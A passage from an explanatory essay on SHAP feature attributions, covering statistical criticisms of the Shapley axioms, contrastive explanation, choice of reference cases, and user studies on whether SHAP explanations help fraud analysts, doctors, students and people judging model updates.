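The two statisticians first question why the Shapley axioms refer to every coalition, or subset of the features. Most subsets predict badly, and the statisticians see no reason to care how a measure behaves on them. The same objection applies to consistency, whose condition also covers every coalition. It has less force for single predictions, where a coalition stands for partial knowledge about a case and not for a separate, badly fitting model.

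They also see no reason why importance should add up to a fixed total, especially when features interact. Local accuracy requires such a total, and dropping it would allow other consistent methods, such as the Banzhaf value. Kumar and colleagues have a similar doubt about linearity, and quote a game theory textbook's description of it as "not nearly so innocent" as the symmetry and dummy properties. Young's theorem doesn't assume linearity, but the Shapley value it derives is still linear.

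Another complaint is that Shapley values are hard to interpret. Verdinelli and Wasserman ask what a value of 7.2 means, and whether a feature with ten times the value of another is ten times as important. For a single prediction, a value of 7.2 means that the feature accounts for 7.2 points of the difference from the base value, averaged over all orders. The question about relative importance has no answer, as the product with values 100 and 1 shows.

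They propose three axioms of their own:

- A feature's importance should be zero exactly when the best prediction doesn't depend on it.
- It should not depend on how the feature is correlated with the others.
- In a linear model, it should equal the square of the feature's coefficient.

Shapley values violate the first two. If ten features are exact copies of each other but the outcome depends on only one, that one gets a tenth of the credit and the other nine share the rest.

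Verdinelli and Wasserman prefer LOCO (leave out covariates), which measures the increase in prediction error after dropping a feature and refitting the model. It takes less computation and is easier to interpret, but it also handles identical features badly. Dropping one of ten identical features doesn't increase the error, so LOCO gives all ten a score of zero. They found ways to remove the effect of correlation, but call this a "Faustian bargain" because it biases the estimates in other ways. They settle on a version of LOCO that divides the increase in error by the part of the feature's variation that the other features can't predict. In a linear model this gives the squared coefficient, as their third axiom requires, provided that the feature isn't an exact copy of another.

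## Whether SHAP explanations help the people who use them

A doctor or loan officer usually sees explanations from only one model. Consistency compares two models, so they can't use it to decide whether to believe a prediction. It can still help them indirectly because, together with symmetry, it rules out some wrong rankings, such as the Saabas method's ranking of fever above cough in Model B. Someone who saw only that explanation couldn't notice the mistake.

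But a correct ranking is useful only if people understand the numbers and need them for their decision. Kumar and colleagues consider several purposes for explanations and argue that SHAP values are poorly suited to all of them. Some people feel that a person is owed an explanation, some want to know how to get a different result, and others want to judge whether the model's rules are acceptable.

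### Contrastive and selective explanations

Part of their argument comes from Miller's 2019 review of research on how people explain things to each other. One of Miller's main findings, which he credits to Lipton's earlier work, is that explanations are contrastive, meaning that people ask why one thing happened and not another. A rejected applicant might ask why the bank turned her down when it accepted her neighbour.

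SHAP compares each prediction with the average prediction, which may not be the comparison people have in mind. In Model A, SHAP explains why a patient has a risk of 80 rather than the average of 20, even though every patient's risk is either 0 or 80.

Miller also found that people are selective, because some contrasts matter more to them than others. Each marginal contribution is a contrast between knowing a feature and not knowing it. SHAP averages these contrasts over all coalitions, and Kumar and colleagues doubt that the average is a sensible summary. In Model A, fever contributes 20 points if the doctor doesn't yet know about the cough and 40 if she does. SHAP reports the average, 30, but a doctor who has already heard the patient cough needs the 40.

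Miller's review gives the example of a beetle species that grows unusually long wings at certain temperatures if it has either of two mutations. Lipton argues that the temperature best explains a beetle's long wings, even if we know which mutation the beetle has, because the temperature was necessary and the other mutation could have had the same effect. Kumar and colleagues see a basic conflict between this preference for necessary causes and SHAP, which divides the prediction among the temperature and the mutations.

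To reproduce the conflict, suppose a model outputs 1 for long wings and 0 for normal ones. We compare a beetle that has the first mutation and lives at the right temperature with one that has neither mutation and lives at the wrong temperature. The wings grow long only when both the temperature and the mutation change, so SHAP gives each a value of 1/2.

### Choosing the reference case

Merrick and Taly (2019) had already proposed supplying the missing contrast by choosing reference cases that fit the question. If we compare the long-winged beetle with one that has the same mutation but lives at the wrong temperature, SHAP gives all the credit to the temperature. If we compare it with a beetle at the same temperature that has neither mutation, SHAP gives all the credit to the mutation. SHAP can therefore give the same answer as Lipton when the reference case matches the contrast in the question.

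Merrick and Taly also show what happens when there are many reference cases. With the marginal value function, a SHAP value is the average of the values from comparing the explained input with each reference case $r$ separately:

$$\phi_i = E_r\bigl[\phi_i(x, r)\bigr].$$

One of their examples is a model that recommends job applicants to a moving company. It gives a score of 1 to men who are good at lifting and 0 to everyone else. For a man who is a good lifter, the separate comparisons are:

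| Reference applicant | Share of applicants | Credit for being male | Credit for lifting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Woman, poor lifter | 10% | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Man, poor lifter | 40% | 0 | 1 |
| Man, good lifter | 50% | 0 | 0 |
| **Weighted average** | | **0.05** | **0.45** |

The averaged SHAP values attribute almost nothing to the applicant's sex. But if we compare him with a woman who is a good lifter, SHAP attributes the whole difference between their predictions to his being male. Someone checking for discrimination needs that comparison, which the average leaves out because the data include no such woman.

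Kumar and colleagues reply that even a well-chosen reference case doesn't tell people what to change. They also illustrate this with the score that peaks at $x = 1$. In the first row of the table, being male and lifting each get 1/2, but changing either one alone would lower the score from 1 to 0. Each 1/2 is the average of the feature's contributions, 0 and 1, in the two orders in which the features can be added. Choosing a reference case settles what SHAP compares the input with, but the formula still averages over orders whenever several features differ.

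### An audit with fraud analysts

If these arguments are right, people will have trouble using SHAP values, but only experiments can show whether they do. In the largest recent experiment, reported in *Rethinking XAI Evaluation*, Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues (2026) collected 3,735 case reviews from 37 people, five of whom were professional fraud analysts. The cases came from five datasets covering card fraud, credit, income and health risks in pregnancy.

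Participants saw a model's risk score and the data for each case. They also saw a bar chart of the four features with the largest attributions and short sentences based on them, except in a comparison condition without explanations. They decided whether the case was a risk, reported their confidence, and rated the explanation as clear or confusing.

The attributions came from eight kinds of Shapley value, which differ only in how they fill in absent features. The "joint-marginal" version draws each absent feature separately, which breaks any correlations between them. The "uniform" version draws values evenly from the whole range. Another version searches for changes to the case that would produce a different prediction. The "filtered conditional" version uses only background cases whose model output falls within a chosen range.

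The table gives odds ratios, adjusted for differences such as case difficulty and participant experience. For accuracy and confidence, 1 means the same as with no explanation. For clarity, 1 means as clear as the average explanation.

| Absent features | Accuracy | Confidence | Clarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline of zeros | 1.04 | 1.20 | 0.57 |
| Baseline of averages | 1.05 | 1.49 | 1.17 |
| Uniform | 0.84 | 1.02 | 0.79 |
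| Marginal | 0.76 | 1.11 | 1.18 |
| Joint-marginal | 1.19 | 1.20 | 1.52 |
| Conditional | 0.99 | 1.58 | 1.23 |
| Counterfactual search | 1.02 | 1.55 | 1.25 |
| Filtered conditional | 0.79 | 1.30 | 0.68 |

No version reliably changed accuracy, but with standard errors of about 0.2, the study could have missed a modest gain or loss. Confidence rose most clearly with the conditional, counterfactual and average-baseline versions. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues warn that greater confidence could lead to automation bias, in which people rely on a system more than they should. The results don't show that this happened, since accuracy didn't reliably fall, but analysts who feel surer without being right more often may check fewer cases.

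The explanations were approximate because the researchers trained neural networks to predict the Shapley values quickly. For most versions, the network picked the correct top feature at least 80% of the time, but this fell to 63% for the conditional version and 53% for the counterfactual search. These two versions raised people's confidence the most, so confidence did not reliably indicate whether an explanation was correct.

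The researchers also tested whether standard benchmarks predict what users think of an explanation. These benchmarks measure properties such as how quickly the model becomes uncertain when the top features are removed, how stable the attributions are, and how few features get most of the credit. None was positively associated with clarity or confidence, and confidence was lower when explanations concentrated the credit on fewer features. The researchers didn't test whether benchmarks predict better decisions, but there was little to predict because the explanations had no reliable effect on accuracy.

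The filtered conditional version concentrated credit the most and scored highest on the benchmark for contrast, yet participants found it confusing. This is compatible with Miller, because the benchmark measures how much attributions change when a small change to the case alters the model's decision, not whether they answer a question the user asked. Participants also couldn't choose the reference cases. The chart showed four features in every condition, so participants had just as much to read when the explanation was more selective.

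The audit found that explanations built on the same Shapley formula can differ greatly in how clear people find them. Because all eight versions use that formula, the audit can't show whether consistency helps.

### Earlier studies of data scientists and students

Kumar and colleagues describe a 2020 study that found similar problems, in which Kaur and colleagues observed and surveyed data scientists using tools that included the SHAP software. Many participants misunderstood what the SHAP output represented but still used it to decide whether a model was ready for deployment.

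In fieldwork by Passi and Jackson (2018) in a company's data science team, managers declared a model useful as soon as they saw that some of its most important features matched their business intuitions. A consistent method would not have prevented this, because the managers were judging the model by whether it agreed with them.

In *A Human-Grounded Evaluation of SHAP for Alert Processing*, Weerts and colleagues tested whether SHAP helps people recognize wrong predictions. They showed 102 students ten people whom a model had classified as earning more than $50,000 a year. The students judged whether each classification was correct, first without SHAP values and then with them. Their accuracy was 59% without SHAP and 61% with it, and a statistical test ruled out a difference of five percentage points or more. They also reported practically the same mental effort both times. A second experiment,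 in which different groups saw the same cases with and without SHAP, found no significant benefit either.

The students' written comments suggest a reason. They took a sensible-looking explanation as evidence that the prediction was right, and trusted the model's score less when the explanation looked odd. But a SHAP value describes what the model did, and a model can use sensible features and still be wrong about a particular person. To recognize the error, users need information that the model lacks or has misused, and an accurate attribution may not reveal it.

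### Studies that found a benefit

Shapley-based explanations have done better when the task is to work out what the model did. In *RankSHAP*, Chowdhury, Zick and Allan (2024) showed 30 people sets of five short passages, with charts of how much each word had contributed to a search model's ranking, and asked them to put the passages in order. On a scale from −1 to 1, agreement with the model's order was 0.56 with RankSHAP, 0.52 with the next best method and 0.23 with random attributions. Participants who saw RankSHAP explanations were also the best at guessing the search query.

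This experiment comes closer than the others to testing consistency, because RankSHAP satisfies a version of the property for rankings and its three competitors don't. But according to Chowdhury and colleagues, the competitors also lack the ranking versions of local accuracy, symmetry and the dummy property, so the results can't show which property helped. RankSHAP's lead in the ordering task was also small. They report it as 19.1%, but the scores of 0.56 and 0.52 give about 8%.

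Doctors also seem to prefer SHAP values to no explanation, and to like them more when a clinical explanation is added. In *Comparison of SHAP and clinician friendly explanations* (2025), 63 surgeons and physicians who had prescribed blood products before surgery made decisions before and after seeing a system's advice. On a 100-point usability scale, the system averaged 60 with results alone, 69 with SHAP values, and 73 with SHAP values and a clinical explanation. Doctors were most willing to accept the advice when they saw the clinical explanation. Greater acceptance helps only if the advice is good, and the same explanation could make bad advice more persuasive.

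The format of an explanation can matter more than the method behind it. *Exploring the Effect of Explanation Content and Format* (2024) compared SHAP with Occlusion-1, which measures how much the prediction changes when one feature is removed. Members of the public and medical students reported understanding and trusting Occlusion-1 more, but much of its advantage came from a preference for text over charts. Occlusion-1 is consistent, since it always uses a feature's contribution when it is added last, but it lacks local accuracy. This preference suggests that attributions don't have to add up to seem understandable.

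Some evidence favours counterfactual explanations, which answer a contrastive question directly by describing a change to the input that would lead to a different prediction. In an experiment reported in *Improving understanding and trust in AI* (2026), participants saw no explanation, feature importance scores, a counterfactual with exact values, or a counterfactual with ranges of values. Only the counterfactual with ranges significantly improved understanding and trust compared with no explanation. Cardiovascular specialists interviewed for *Prescribing a dose of transparency* mostly agreed that SHAP is excellent for a quick overview, but wanted counterfactuals for predictions that seemed uncertain.

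Better understanding doesn't guarantee better decisions, though. *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (2025) reports that explanation interfaces increased people's understanding and trust, and suggests that these increases partly explain why people relied too much on the AI system.

### Comparing versions of a model

Consistency is directly useful to a company or hospital that wants to know what a model update has changed. Suppose the organization calculates SHAP values for the same test cases under the old and new versions, using the marginal value function and the same background data. If a feature's SHAP value falls, consistency guarantees that at least one of its contributions has fallen. If none of the feature's contributions has changed, its SHAP value stays the same.

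An inconsistent method can mislead people about how two models differ. Someone who used the Saabas method to compare Models A and B, for example, might wrongly report that the new model relies less on cough and more on fever.

Comparing SHAP values across model versions works only if the background data stay fixed. Companies may be tempted to draw the background data from each version's own training data. In a linear model, if nearly everyone in the new data has the same value for a feature, a person with that value will get a SHAP value close to zero for it, even if the feature's weight hasn't changed. The counterfactual and filtered SHAP versions in the 2026 audit have a similar problem. They choose background cases based on the model's predictions, so updating the model can change those cases even when the data stay the same.

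Software that estimates SHAP values by sampling feature orders should also use the same orders for both versions of the model. Both estimates then average a feature's contributions over the same orders, so they satisfy consistency even though they aren't exact. With different random orders, a feature's attribution could fall by chance even if every contribution rose.

The closest user study is *Watch Out for Updates* (Wang and Yin, 2023), which reports one experiment on recognizing poisonous mushrooms, with 361 valid participants, and two on predicting loan defaults, with 394 and 412. Each participant made 30 decisions with help from a model, and the researchers announced an update to the model halfway through. The explanations highlighted the two features with the highest SHAP values in favour of the prediction. Depending on the group, the explanations after the update highlighted the same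 features as the old model's would have, about half of them, or almost none. The updated model's predictions were the same in every group.

Participants could notice the changes, especially if they had understood the old model's patterns, but the changes didn't reliably affect how often they followed the model's advice. In the loan experiments, their trust depended on whether the new explanations fitted what they already believed. Among those who had understood the old model best, reported trust rose by about half a standard deviation when sensible features such as credit score replaced irrelevant ones such as the month of the loan. It fell by about as much when irrelevant features replaced sensible ones.

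Wang and Yin also found that participants who noticed more change in the explanations tended to think the model had become more accurate, even though the groups received identical predictions. Any company that shows customers new explanations after an update therefore risks making them think the model has improved when it hasn't. *Assessing Policy Updates* (2025) cites other research in which people often kept trusting a system after an update had made it worse.

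Wang and Yin chose SHAP partly for its consistency, but their experiments don't test the property. Participants saw only the names and values of the top two features, not the attributions, and they saw different cases before and after the update. No group used an inconsistent method. Nobody appears to have tested whether consistent attributions help people understand an update. An experiment could give reviewers either SHAP or Saabas values for the same patients under Models A and B, then count how many correctly say which symptom the new model relies on more.
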